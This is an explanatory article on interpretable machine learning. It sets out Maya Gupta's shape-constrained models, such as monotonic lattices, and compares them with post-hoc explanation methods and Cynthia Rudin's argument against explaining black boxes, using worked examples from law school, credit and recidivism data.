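# Maya Gupta's case for building interpretable machine learning models instead of explaining black boxes afterward

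## Two ways to make a model understandable, and Gupta's part in the debate

Researchers in interpretable machine learning try to make the behavior of trained models understandable to people. Some train whatever model predicts best and then use a separate method to explain its predictions, an approach called post-hoc explanation. Others restrict the model before training so that people can understand the model itself, or some stated part of its behavior, without a separate method. Such a model is called interpretable by design. Maya Gupta, who led the Glass Box team at Google, worked on this second approach. A typical rule in her papers is that a higher exam score can never lower an applicant's result, whatever the training data contain.

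### Features, black boxes and sparse data

A trained model is a formula with numbers, called parameters, that a computer has tuned to fit past examples. The formula's inputs are called features. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) use a linear model as an example of one that is easy to understand. It predicts salary from two features, age and years of schooling, by multiplying each by one parameter and adding the results, so anyone can read off how much an extra year of schooling adds to the predicted salary.

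A neural network instead passes the features through layer after layer of sums and simple nonlinear steps. It can have millions or billions of parameters, and none of them belongs to one feature alone. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, each built from a different random sample of the data. It is just as hard to follow as a neural network, because a person can follow one tree but not five hundred. People call models like these black boxes, and they also use the term for any model, however simple, that its owner keeps secret. Rudner and Toner think the term is not quite right for neural networks, because researchers know what arithmetic the network performs and can look at every parameter. But researchers lack a way to connect those numbers with the concepts people care about, such as why the network labeled a cat as a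 dog.

The flexibility of these models also makes them prone to overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training examples instead of the underlying pattern. Where examples are sparse, two or three odd cases can bend the fitted curve because there are no neighboring examples to cancel them out.

Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, demonstrate the problem with law school records. They trained a small neural network on 19,064 examples to predict whether a person would pass the bar exam from their undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance test. They supposed that a school used the output to guide admissions or scholarships. At an LSAT score of 15 (a low score on the old scale in these records), the network's output was higher for a GPA of 2.7 than for a GPA of 3.5. At a GPA of 2.5, it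 was higher for an LSAT score of 10 than for 15. Gradient boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, produced the same kind of reversal. The examples are unevenly distributed, and Wang and Gupta suggest that the models overfit where there are few of them. They add that clean data could have a similar effect if, for example, one large university gave every student a 2.7, because that GPA would then reflect the university more than the student.

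None of this showed in the accuracy figures. On test cases kept out of training, the neural network classified 94.89% correctly, against 94.97% for a model that Wang and Gupta had constrained so that higher grades or test scores could never lower its prediction. Presumably the test cases cluster where the training cases do, so errors where there are few cases barely affect accuracy. Milani Fard (2020), a Google engineer, warns on the TensorFlow blog that the queries a model receives in use often look different from its training data, and that neural networks and forests can then act "unexpectedly and even wildly".

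### Explaining the black box afterward

Suppose the school keeps its neural network and rejects an applicant with a GPA of 3.5 and an LSAT score of 15, and the applicant asks why.

A local approximation method builds a small, readable model that imitates the network near this one applicant. The standard example, LIME (2016), generates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs each one through the network, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's parameters are the explanation. They give the amount that an extra LSAT point or an extra tenth of a grade point adds to the score near this applicant. In this case the parameter for GPA could well be negative, and although the explanation would then be correct, the network would still give lower scores for better grades.

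An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches the original model, and it depends on which cases one checks. Some local methods fit their explanations to a finite set of data, as AIhub's *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (2021) notes, so the explanations may not match the model well on unseen cases. The explanation can therefore be unreliable where data is sparse, just as the network was.

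A feature-attribution method divides the output among the features. SHAP, from 2017, does so with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a team's winnings among its players. Let $v(S)$ be the network's average output when the features in the set $S$ take this applicant's values and the rest vary over a reference group. With two features, the credit for GPA is

$$\phi_{\text{GPA}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{\text{GPA}\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{\text{GPA},\text{LSAT}\}) - v(\{\text{LSAT}\})\big],$$

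which averages the effect of adding GPA first with the effect of adding it after the LSAT score. Take some invented numbers. The average output is 0.80; fixing only GPA gives 0.84, fixing only the LSAT score gives 0.60, and fixing both gives 0.56. GPA then gets a credit of zero and the LSAT score gets −0.24, and the two add up, as they always must, to the gap between this applicant and the average. The school could truthfully report that GPA made no net difference. Yet the zero is an average of +0.04 and −0.04: good grades help in general and hurt at this LSAT score, and the single figure hides the reversal.

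Saliency maps similarly show which areas of an image contributed most to a model's classification of it. Rudner and Toner describe a map showing that a classifier identified a sailboat partly from the ocean around it. But they note that such maps do not help a person understand what might have led to a different outcome, which is usually what a rejected applicant wants to know.

### Restricting the model before training

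The school could instead decide in advance that a higher GPA or LSAT score must never lower the output as long as the other feature stays the same. Rules about how the output may change as inputs change are shape constraints, and this one is monotonicity. For a feature $z$ and all the other features $x$, Wang and Gupta write it as

$$f(x, z+\delta) \ge f(x, z) \quad \text{for every } x,\ z \text{ and } \delta > 0.$$

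They applied it to a generalized additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves. During training, they kept both curves from falling. Since this rule covers the whole length of each curve, it also holds for combinations of GPA and LSAT scores with hardly any examples. Narayan and Zhao (2020) point out in *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* that the school could announce before training, "The learned function never penalizes higher GPA and higher LSAT scores."

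Wang and Gupta also trained the same additive model without the constraint, and it too penalized some people for a higher GPA. An additive model with two features is about as readable as a model can be, since two small graphs show all of it. Readability would have let the school notice the fault but did not prevent it. The constraint guarantees that a GPA of 3.5 did the rejected applicant no harm compared with a lower one, but the applicant would need to see the model's curves to learn how much either feature counted.

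Other researchers who restrict the model in advance put more emphasis on keeping it small. Cynthia Rudin, whose 2019 paper urged people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions, tends to favor sparse models, which use few enough features or rules for a person to understand the whole model. In the 2021 review *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and colleagues complain that most writing on explanation takes the black box for granted and does not address whether an interpretable model would be as accurate.

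Reviewers of the field tend to separate the two approaches. Kim and Doshi-Velez, in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, list interpretable models and post-hoc inspection of outputs as different categories, and Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, distinguishes "glass box" from explainable algorithms. But credit modelers have reason to combine them. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses Shapley values to tell people why a lender refused them. In its worked example, six of ten variables should have a monotone relationship with the probability of default, so the authors built that constraint into their neural network before computing explanations. They argue that a model that violates these basic requirements will not yield reasonable explanations, whatever method is used to compute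 them.

Constraints of this kind have spread beyond one team. Popular software for gradient boosted trees lets users set them for individual features, and according to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), they are an increasingly standard part of credit modeling, alongside the older scorecards that still dominate much regulated lending. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026) criticizes how researchers report the accuracy lost to constraints, but accepts that constraints help with extrapolation, auditing and defending a model to regulators.

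### Gupta's career and public statements

Gupta studied electrical engineering and economics at Rice University and finished a PhD at Stanford in 2003. She was an associate professor of electrical engineering at the University of Washington before she joined Google in 2012, according to an undated biography from the Sloan Film Summit. She also founded a company that makes wooden jigsaw puzzles, and one of her papers later used its sales figures as a test dataset. At Google she ran the Glass Box team, which aimed to make machine learning "more controllable and interpretable, without sacrificing accuracy", according to Google Research's *Athena* page.

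It is less certain where Gupta works now. The biography describes her as head of the team, but it is undated, so it may not describe her position in 2026. *Global Optimization Networks* (Zhao, Louidor and colleagues, 4 February 2022), which lists Gupta as last author, has a Google Research heading and gives a non-Google e-mail address for her. The paper uses shape constraints to predict which input gives the best result, such as how many copies of a new book to print, and does not discuss the debate over explanation.

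Her statements that bear on the debate run from 2015 to 2020:

- May 2015, with journal publication in 2016. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, trained monotonic lattices, which are tables of output values with interpolation between the entries. Gupta and Eric Garcia had proposed training such tables in 2009, and early uses included modeling color printers.
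- September 2017. Gupta spoke on controlling machine learning at a symposium held by PAIR, a Google research group on people and AI. A listener's live notes survive as Joho the Blog's *Maya Gupta on controlling machine learning*. The blogger warns readers to expect bad paraphrases, so the notes are a poor basis for quoting her.
- 11 October 2017. Gupta, Pfeifer and You (2017), in *TensorFlow Lattice*, announced free software for building these models.
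- 2018. Gupta, Bahri and colleagues, in *Diminishing Returns Shape Constraints for Interpretability and Regularization*, added rules under which each further unit of a feature matters less than the one before.
- 2019. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Shape Constraints for Set Functions*, wrote that guarantees make a model "easier to explain and debug".
- 2020. Besides the law school paper with Wang, Gupta, Louidor and colleagues, in *Multidimensional Shape Constraints*, proposed rules that govern several features together.

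Gupta's colleagues alone wrote two 2020 blog posts that often appear alongside these. Milani Fard wrote the 10 February post and thanks Gupta among other contributors. Narayan and Zhao wrote the November post.

Gupta says very little in these texts about post-hoc explanation. Her most direct remark on black boxes is in the introduction to the 2016 journal paper, where she and her colleagues write that a black box "may be unacceptable" because users "may require guarantees that the function will behave sensibly for all samples". They add that users prefer functions that are easier to understand and debug. They do not consider there whether an explanation could make up for the missing guarantees. Later in the paper, they name two themes in earlier work on interpretability, interpretable types of function and a preference for simpler functions, neither of which involves explaining a finished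 black box. This may be partly because the text first circulated in May 2015, before LIME.

It cannot explain why the 2018 paper by Gupta and colleagues, which has interpretability in its title, names no post-hoc method, since such methods were well known by then. The October 2017 blog post names none either. Where her papers do mention explaining a model, the word seems to mean only that a person can sum up the model in a sentence because its behavior follows known rules. In the 2018 paper, a model of car sales counts as more interpretable because one can say that more expensive cars sell less and that a given price difference matters less as prices rise. The claim in *Multidimensional Shape Constraints* that constraints "increase explainability" is easiest to read the same way.

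So the contrast between her approach and post-hoc explanation is largely implied, but readers can draw an argument from her premises. If users need assurance about every possible input, including untested ones, a method that describes predictions one at a time after training cannot provide it, however faithful its descriptions are to the model. A good explanation might show the rejected applicant the dip between a GPA of 2.7 and one of 3.5, but it could not rule out other dips that might affect the next applicant.

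## Gupta's case for guaranteeing behavior before training

People often know how an output should respond to an input before anyone collects data. All else being equal, a road takes longer to drive when traffic is heavier, and a used car is worth less the more miles it has. Gupta argues that a flexible model trained only on examples may not learn such relationships, especially where examples are scarce. A constraint makes them hold for every possible input, including untested ones.

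### The coffee shop recommender

In the October 2017 blog post, Gupta and colleagues imagine a system that recommends coffee shops. If two cafes are the same in every other way, users should get the closer one. The training examples come from Tokyo, where most users have many cafes nearby, so the data contain little reliable information about long distances. A flexible model fits these examples accurately but overfits the noise, and it scores a cafe 10 km away above the same cafe at 5 km. Few people in Tokyo would notice, but in Texas, where cafes are farther apart, many more requests would involve the distances that the model scores incorrectly, and the system would sometimes recommend the farther cafe. A second model, constrained so that the score never rises with distance, fits the Tokyo examples well and gives sensible results in Texas.

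The post gives no accuracy figures for either curve, so the example shows how the failure happens but not how common it is. The closest real case is a YouTube ranking model from the 2016 paper. Constraints slightly lowered that model's accuracy on recorded clicks but improved its results in live use.

Narayan and Zhao tried to fix the curve with ordinary regularization, which adds a penalty in training that favors smoother or simpler curves. In their version of the example, a cafe 30 km away still scored higher than one at 20 km. A smoothness penalty penalizes a gentle rise no more than an equally gentle fall.

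A constraint can also enforce a goal that conflicts with the training data. In the YouTube study, Gupta and colleagues observed that users want fresh videos in the long run but may click on familiar ones. A model trained on clicks could therefore learn to rank fresh videos lower. Requiring that the score never fall as freshness rises prevents this without changing the training labels. The rule still holds when engineers retrain the model on new data. In their 2018 paper, Gupta and colleagues compare shape constraints to *poka-yoke*, the manufacturing practice of designing a process so that workers cannot make a particular mistake.

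### How a lattice keeps the promise

Gupta's team mostly built these guarantees into lattices. A lattice is a table of output values at regularly spaced input points, like the sine tables in old textbooks, and the model interpolates between them. Training adjusts the table's entries. With two features and two points for each, the table has four entries, one at each corner of a square. The online guide to the lattice software for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, compares the entries to the heights of four poles and the model's output to a cloth pulled tight over them.

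One lattice in the 2016 paper has the values 0 at the lower left, 1 at the lower right, 0.4 at the upper left and 0.4 at the upper right. Suppose that it scores cafes. Let $x$, the horizontal feature, be the quality of the coffee and $y$, the vertical feature, be how near the cafe is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The interpolation formula is

$$f(x,y) = \theta_{LL}(1-x)(1-y) + \theta_{LR}\,x(1-y) + \theta_{UL}(1-x)y + \theta_{UR}\,xy,$$

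where $\theta_{LL}$ is the lower left entry, $\theta_{LR}$ the lower right, and so on. The four weights always add up to 1, and a corner's weight grows as the point moves toward it. For a good cafe at a middling distance, with $x = 0.75$ and $y = 0.5$, the calculation is

$$f = 0.125(0) + 0.375(1) + 0.125(0.4) + 0.375(0.4) = 0.575.$$

This table breaks the coffee-shop rule. On the left side, where the coffee is worst, the output rises from 0 to 0.4 as the cafe gets nearer. On the right side, where the coffee is best, it falls from 1 to 0.4. Our good cafe's score would also fall, from 0.75 at the greatest distance to 0.4 next door.

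The rule requires the upper right entry to be at least as large as the lower right one. The table closest to the original that satisfies this has 0.7 in both right corners, with a sum of squared changes of $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$. Lowering the 1 to 0.4, or raising the 0.4 to 1, would give 0.36. The right side is now flat, which monotonicity allows. The good cafe's score rises from 0.525 at the greatest distance to 0.625 next door, and better coffee still never lowers a score.

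Mathematicians call this nearest allowed change a projection. A single projection after training would give the allowed table closest to the old one, which may not be the allowed table that best fits the data. Narayan and Zhao explain that their software therefore repeatedly takes a small step toward a better fit and then projects the entries back onto the constraints.

It may seem odd that comparing a few corners can settle the matter for infinitely many points. The reason is in the slope of the output as $y$ increases:

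$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial y} = (1-x)(\theta_{UL}-\theta_{LL}) + x(\theta_{UR}-\theta_{LR}).$$

This is a weighted average of the rise along the left side and the rise along the right side, with weights $1-x$ and $x$ that are never negative, so if neither side falls, the function can't fall anywhere between them. This condition is also necessary, because points on the two sides are possible inputs. In the original table, the slope is $0.4 - x$, so being closer hurt every cafe with quality above 0.4. After the repair, the slope is $0.4(1-x)$, which is never negative.

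Gupta and colleagues proved in 2016 that the same holds for any number of features. Checking a lattice with $D$ features and two points for each takes $D \cdot 2^{D-1}$ comparisons if every feature must be monotonic, which is 4 for two features and 80 for five. In larger tables, the same reasoning applies to each cell of the grid. Other flexible models are harder to check. A deep decision tree requires comparing all pairs of leaves, and a general polynomial requires finding out whether its slope ever changes sign. Some earlier researchers penalized violations at sampled points, which encourages monotonicity but does not guarantee it elsewhere.

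"Every possible input" includes values outside the range the designers planned for. The software described in the 2018 paper treats such a value as the nearest one inside the range, so the output stays constant beyond that range and cannot reverse direction.

### A few parameters that people can read

The output of a lattice with two points per feature can change only in a straight line as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. That is too rigid for a feature like distance, where the first kilometer probably matters much more than the twentieth. Adding points would help, but the lattice's size is the product of the number of points for each feature, so it grows quickly.

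Gupta's team instead passed each feature through a calibrator, a learned curve made of straight segments that rescales the feature before it enters the lattice. The team trained the calibrators and the lattice together. In a 2016 study on matching business listings, the learned calibrator for distance in meters was roughly logarithmic, so it stretched short distances and compressed long ones. A calibrator can also turn categories, such as countries, into numbers. If neither the calibrator nor the lattice ever reverses direction, the combination cannot either, so the guarantee still holds.

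Calibrators can greatly reduce the number of parameters a model needs. In another 2016 study, models used five features to score how well an advertisement matched a search query. Without calibrators, the best lattice had four points per feature, or $4^5 = 1{,}024$ parameters. With five-point calibrators, two points per feature were enough, and the whole model had $2^5 + 5 \times 5 = 57$ parameters with no loss of accuracy.

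Each of these 57 numbers also has a meaning. A lattice entry is the model's output when every feature is at one end of its range, and a calibrator entry is the rescaled value of one feature at one point. A weight in the middle of a neural network can't be interpreted this way. After retraining a lattice of the same structure on new data, an engineer can compare the old and new tables entry by entry to see what changed.

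The calibrators can be informative on their own. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) predicted product sales from customer reviews in *Interpretable Set Functions* and plotted the curves their model learned. The model treated two-star reviews as just as bad as one-star reviews, and three-star reviews as equivalent to four-star reviews. Differences in length had no effect among reviews shorter than 25 words or among those longer than 50.

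Even so, 32 table entries are more than most people can keep in mind, and the number doubles with each added feature. On Gupta's view, a person can still understand something definite about the model without taking in the whole table. Cotter and colleagues argue that monotonicity helps most with nonlinear models because users know the property holds no matter how complex the model is.

### Diminishing returns, trust and dominance

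Monotonicity fixes only the direction of an effect. Gupta and her colleagues added other shape constraints for people who know more than that.

Under **diminishing returns**, the subject of the 2018 paper, each additional unit of a feature counts for less. A renter, for example, should strongly prefer an apartment of 60 square meters to one of 50, but care less about the difference between 100 and 90. The output therefore rises or falls less steeply as the feature increases. A calibrator consists of straight segments, so the constraint only has to require that each segment be no steeper than the one before it. With the standard interpolation, the lattice is straight in each feature, so it adds no bend of its own and only has to be monotonic.

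**Trust** applies when one feature indicates how reliable another is. Milani Fard gives the example of restaurants, where a star rating should matter more if it rests on many reviews. Suppose that with few reviews, going from the lowest rating to the highest raises a restaurant's score from 0.4 to 0.6. With many reviews, the same change must raise the score by at least 0.2. In their 2020 paper, Gupta and colleagues also describe a version in which the range of scores with many reviews must contain the range with few, as 0.2 to 0.9 contains 0.4 to 0.6, so a bad rating lowers the score more and a good one raises it more when there are many reviews.

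**Dominance** means that one feature must matter more than another. For example, one might require a model that predicts clicks on a web link to respond more strongly to the link's past click rate than to the average rate for the whole website. The simplest version compares slopes, so it depends on the units of the two features. A looser version compares how much the output can change as each feature varies over its full range.

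Gupta comes close to comparing dominance directly with post-hoc methods. She and her colleagues note that there are already many ways to measure a feature's importance in a trained model, such as dropping the feature and seeing how much accuracy falls. These measurements depend on the data, and it is difficult to train a model that guarantees a chosen ranking of features. Dominance is a property of the function itself, so it does not change when the data change.

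All of these rules depend on the beliefs behind them being correct. In the 2016 case studies, engineers who knew the application supplied the rules, and the paper includes cases where a plausible rule would be wrong. A very large number of views is usually a good sign for a video, but it may also mean that everyone has already seen it. A car loses value with age until it becomes a classic. For such cases, the later software offers **unimodality**, which allows a single peak or valley, but someone has to know about the exception to choose this option.

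### Rules about individuals: the law school study

The 2020 law school study applied the same method to ethics. Wang and Gupta found that a neural network penalized higher grades. The network had only about as many parameters as their additive model, which had 20 for each of its two curves, so even small models can have these reversals.

The constrained model's lead in test accuracy (94.97% against 94.89%) is too small to count in its favor. The test set had about 5,400 students, so the lead is about four people. In the full dataset, 94.86% of students passed the bar, so predicting a pass for everyone would have done almost as well as any of the models. The study is better evidence that reversals arise easily and that the constraint removed them here without a visible loss of accuracy.

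Wang and Gupta found a similar fault in an unconstrained additive model trained on credit records from Taiwan. The model predicted a lower risk of default for people five or six months behind on payments than for people two or three months behind. Only 122 of the training examples involved payments three or more months late.

Wang and Gupta call their constraints deontological, after the branch of ethics in which an action is right if it follows a rule or duty. Most research on fairness in machine learning is consequentialist because it focuses on results, such as how often each group gets a loan. Wang and Gupta's rules limit how a model may treat any one person. Some forbid penalizing a person for a good attribute, and others favor the less fortunate, as when an emergency room gives priority to whoever has waited longer among otherwise similar patients.

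Modelers may deliberately impose a rule of this kind that contradicts the data. Wang and Gupta give a toy example in which past reviewers of job applications discriminated by age, so a model trained on their scores penalizes candidates with many years of experience. A constraint would remove the penalty but might well lower accuracy on test data that contain the same discrimination.

However, a rule about individuals does not make group averages equal. Suppose a college requires that a poorer applicant never score below a richer one with the same grades. In an invented example, poorer applicants score 0.85 with good grades and 0.45 with weak ones, while richer applicants score 0.80 and 0.40. The poorer applicant scores higher at each grade level. But if 90% of the richer applicants and only 10% of the poorer ones have good grades, the richer group averages 0.76 and the poorer group 0.49.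 This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and Wang and Gupta use a similar case as a counterexample to their own method.

They do prove that the richer group's average can be at most $C$ times the poorer group's, where $C$ is the largest ratio between the share of richer applicants and the share of poorer applicants at any level of grades. In the invented case, $C$ is 90% divided by 10%, or 9, so the limit has little practical use when the groups differ that much.

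Equal averages do not protect individuals either. Wang and Gupta imagine a sports team that accepts every man above a certain height and every woman below it. If men and women had the same distribution of heights and the cutoff were the median, the team would accept half of each group, but at any given height it would accept only one sex.

In practice the two aims can support each other. Using data on school projects seeking donations, Wang and Gupta required that a model never score a project lower for coming from a poorer school or reaching more students. The largest gap in selection rates at the expense of poorer schools shrank from 0.70 to 0.02 percentage points with two features, and from 0.75 to 0.26 with 28. These gaps were small to begin with. Wang and Gupta also warn that a model can still discriminate through unconstrained features that are correlated with the sensitive one.

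### The wider idea of control in the 2017 talk

Gupta had presented shape constraints as one of several ways to control a model in her September 2017 talk at the PAIR symposium. According to a live-blogger's notes on Joho the Blog, which only paraphrase her, she gave the coffee-shop example, set in Montana instead of Texas, and then discussed targets for groups. One could require a model to be as accurate in India as in the United States, or a college to accept students from both countries at the same rate. The blogger sums up her attitude as "Just tell us what you want and we'll do it". In one of her examples, the fairness target lowered accuracy somewhat.

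Other targets in the notes concern particular sets of examples. A hundred hand-labeled cases are too few to train on, but engineers can require the model to get about 95% of them right. When improving an existing system, they can require the new model to change fewer than 2% of the old one's decisions.

These targets offer weaker assurance than monotonicity because an acceptance rate is an average over some set of people. A model that meets the target on the training data may miss it on the next year's applicants, whereas a lattice whose corners are in the right order is monotonic for everyone. Wang and Gupta later counted this difference as an advantage of shape constraints. According to the notes, Gupta also acknowledged that equalizing results for men and women requires data on each person's sex, which may be hard to obtain for privacy reasons.

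The notes describe Gupta as an optimist about machine learning who still thought "we need more work on the steering wheel". She seems to have meant that people are not always sure where they want to go with the technology and need controls that are easier to use.

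## Rudin's 2019 argument and how it differs from Gupta's

Gupta argued for guarantees and mostly left post-hoc explanation alone, but Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, attacked it directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, people should use models they can understand instead of black boxes with explanations attached. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2019, so most people cite it by that year.

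### Why a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model, $g$, that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box, $f$, does. If $g(x) = f(x)$ for every input $x$, nobody needs $f$, because the readable model gives all the same answers. If people still need $f$, then $g(x) \neq f(x)$ for some input $x$, and the explanation is wrong for that input.

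An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. The person who receives it can't tell when it is wrong, so Rudin concludes that they have no good reason to trust either the explanation or the black box.

Close agreement also doesn't show that the two models use the same features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica accused it of racial bias. By Rudin's account, the journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that their model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear model has to fit a straight line to the effect of age, and because race and age are correlated, race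 can make up for some of the error in that fit. The linear model could therefore depend on race even if COMPAS does not. COMPAS could still produce unequal results, since a score can disadvantage a racial group without using race. Rudin argues that ProPublica's model did not reveal how COMPAS works, and she suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Other explanations are correct but leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky, one marking the evidence for "husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look almost the same. Saliency maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label, and readers can't see this when researchers publish only the map for the correct label.

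Rudin thinks explanations can be useful. She describes a neural network for reading X-rays that was using the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine and nothing about the patient's health. She writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed this.

She also has practical objections to black boxes in court. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is. A judge who can't see the formula may not know this, and would have trouble working out how much to adjust for it. COMPAS also requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on a form is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%.

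### Three rules that match COMPAS

Rudin's advice would be hard to follow if interpretable models predicted much worse. She reports that on data from Broward County, Florida, the following rules have error rates similar to those of COMPAS:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
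3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.

In all other cases, the model predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimizing

$$\text{fraction of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, for example, an extra rule is worth including only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without examining them. On the Broward County data, it found the best list in under a minute.

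The comparison is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests it would be an interpretable model if its owner published it. Her argument against complicated models is more general. Many datasets allow a large set of very different models that predict about equally well. She calls this the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The larger the set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model.

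Rudin proposes two policies. The stronger one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. The weaker one would require an organization that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are, which would force it to try them. She thinks a legal right to an explanation, as in the European Union's data protection rules, is easy to undermine because it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate.

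Her stronger proposal would threaten companies that charge for each prediction, since no one would pay for predictions they could make themselves from three public rules. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model that anyone can then use. She also concedes that applying the ban too broadly could keep companies out of areas where machine learning might benefit society.

### Replies from defenders of explanation

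Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can help doctors without reproducing the model's reasoning. People rely on human experts even though the reasons experts give often don't match how they reached their judgments. Their best evidence is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays with help from an AI system. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system's answers came with saliency maps than without them. With the maps, they were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

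That is a real benefit from a kind of explanation Rudin singles out for criticism. But the comparison is with a black box that lacks explanations, not with Rudin's alternative, an equally accurate interpretable model. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge one study in which explanations made people and the system perform worse together, and another in which explanations sometimes made people more inclined to accept the machine's answer uncritically.

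Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, questions whether an explanation has to be exact. Scientists have not traditionally demanded strict fidelity to the truth, and they often distort their models on purpose. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, yet it explains why the pressure in a tire rises when the tire heats up. This is a good answer to the claim that inexact explanations are worthless. However, physicists know that the gas law breaks down at high pressures and low temperatures. A rejected applicant who gets a LIME explanation usually doesn't know when it fails, so Rudin's worry about the unidentified 10% remains.

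Watson (2021), in *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, reports the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. They already prescribe lithium without being sure how it works. Rudin's proposals are compatible with this view because her ban applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well, so a hospital could keep an opaque model that saved more lives. The remaining dispute is over how often such cases arise. Rudin writes that she has yet to find one in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance.

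How one measures outcomes also matters, because a model can be accurate on past records and still lead to worse outcomes. Watson retells a case in which a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had a relatively high survival rate in the hospital's records, but only because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. If another hospital had used the network to decide who needed intensive care, some patients with asthma might have died.

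### Recent tests of the argument

In *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* (2024), Chang, Xia and colleagues tested the explanation method SHAP on a model whose workings they knew. They trained a regression model on about 1.2 million hospital stays to predict whether patients would die or return to the hospital within 30 days. SHAP's explanations were inconsistent with how the model made its predictions. The researchers are hardly neutral, since they describe post-hoc explanation as a way to "market" black boxes, but because they used a regression model, they could compare SHAP's explanations with a correct answer. Other researchers have published many negative results about explanations of single predictions, according to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), which describes the debate as ongoing.

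Selbæk and Hammer's September 2026 study, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, gives some evidence for the opposite view. They tested how much of a black box one can rebuild from its explanations. For SHAP, they drew a curve for each feature showing its average credit at each value, then added up the curves to make predictions. They did this on 13 datasets, with four kinds of black box. The scores below are the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

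| Predictor | Average score |
|---|---|
| Black boxes | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained directly on the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP explanations | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME explanations | 0.845 |

The black boxes were slightly more accurate than the interpretable additive model, and the SHAP explanations carried nearly as much information about the outcome as the additive model did. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that an accurate black box with explanations "performs well", though they don't think this settles the debate.

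Their other results are more favorable to Rudin. Even after they adjusted the weights of the SHAP curves to improve the match, the rebuilt predictor accounted for only about 82% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions. They attribute the remaining gap in accuracy to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, which a sum of separate curves can't represent. So the explanations, at least in this form, left out the part of the black boxes that made them more accurate than the additive model.

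In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues more specifically that accuracy and simplicity go together where outcomes are noisy. Two people with the same criminal record may behave differently after release, so no model can predict arrests perfectly, and many models are about equally good. Recognizing objects in photographs is different because a picture of a chair always shows a chair. She accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate there and in language processing.

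In April 2026, Rudin gave a keynote at a conference of INFORMS, a professional society for analytics. According to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), she proposed that training software return all the sufficiently good models instead of just one. Users could then filter them by fairness, policy requirements or monotonicity. Her group has built systems that do this for decision trees.

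### Where Rudin and Gupta part

Rudin's 2019 paper gives monotonicity as an example of structural knowledge that an interpretable model might obey. Rudin cites Gupta's 2016 paper on monotonic lattices for this (reference 8) and thanks Gupta in the acknowledgments.

Rudin and Gupta both restrict the model in advance, and both doubt that this must make it less accurate, but their reasons seem to differ. Rudin expects to find a simple model among the many good ones, whereas Gupta can expect a well-chosen rule to reduce accuracy only slightly, because it mostly excludes functions that would have been wrong.

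They differ more over what a person needs to know about the model. Rudin describes a spectrum of interpretable models, from fully transparent ones, where people understand how all the variables act together, to models that are "lightly constrained in model form". Her first example of the latter is a model whose output must increase as one variable increases. She often favors sparse models because people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two. For Gupta, a model may be too large for anyone to take in, provided that the chosen behaviors hold. A lattice has readable parameters, but once it has many features, it is much harder to take in than a list of three rules.

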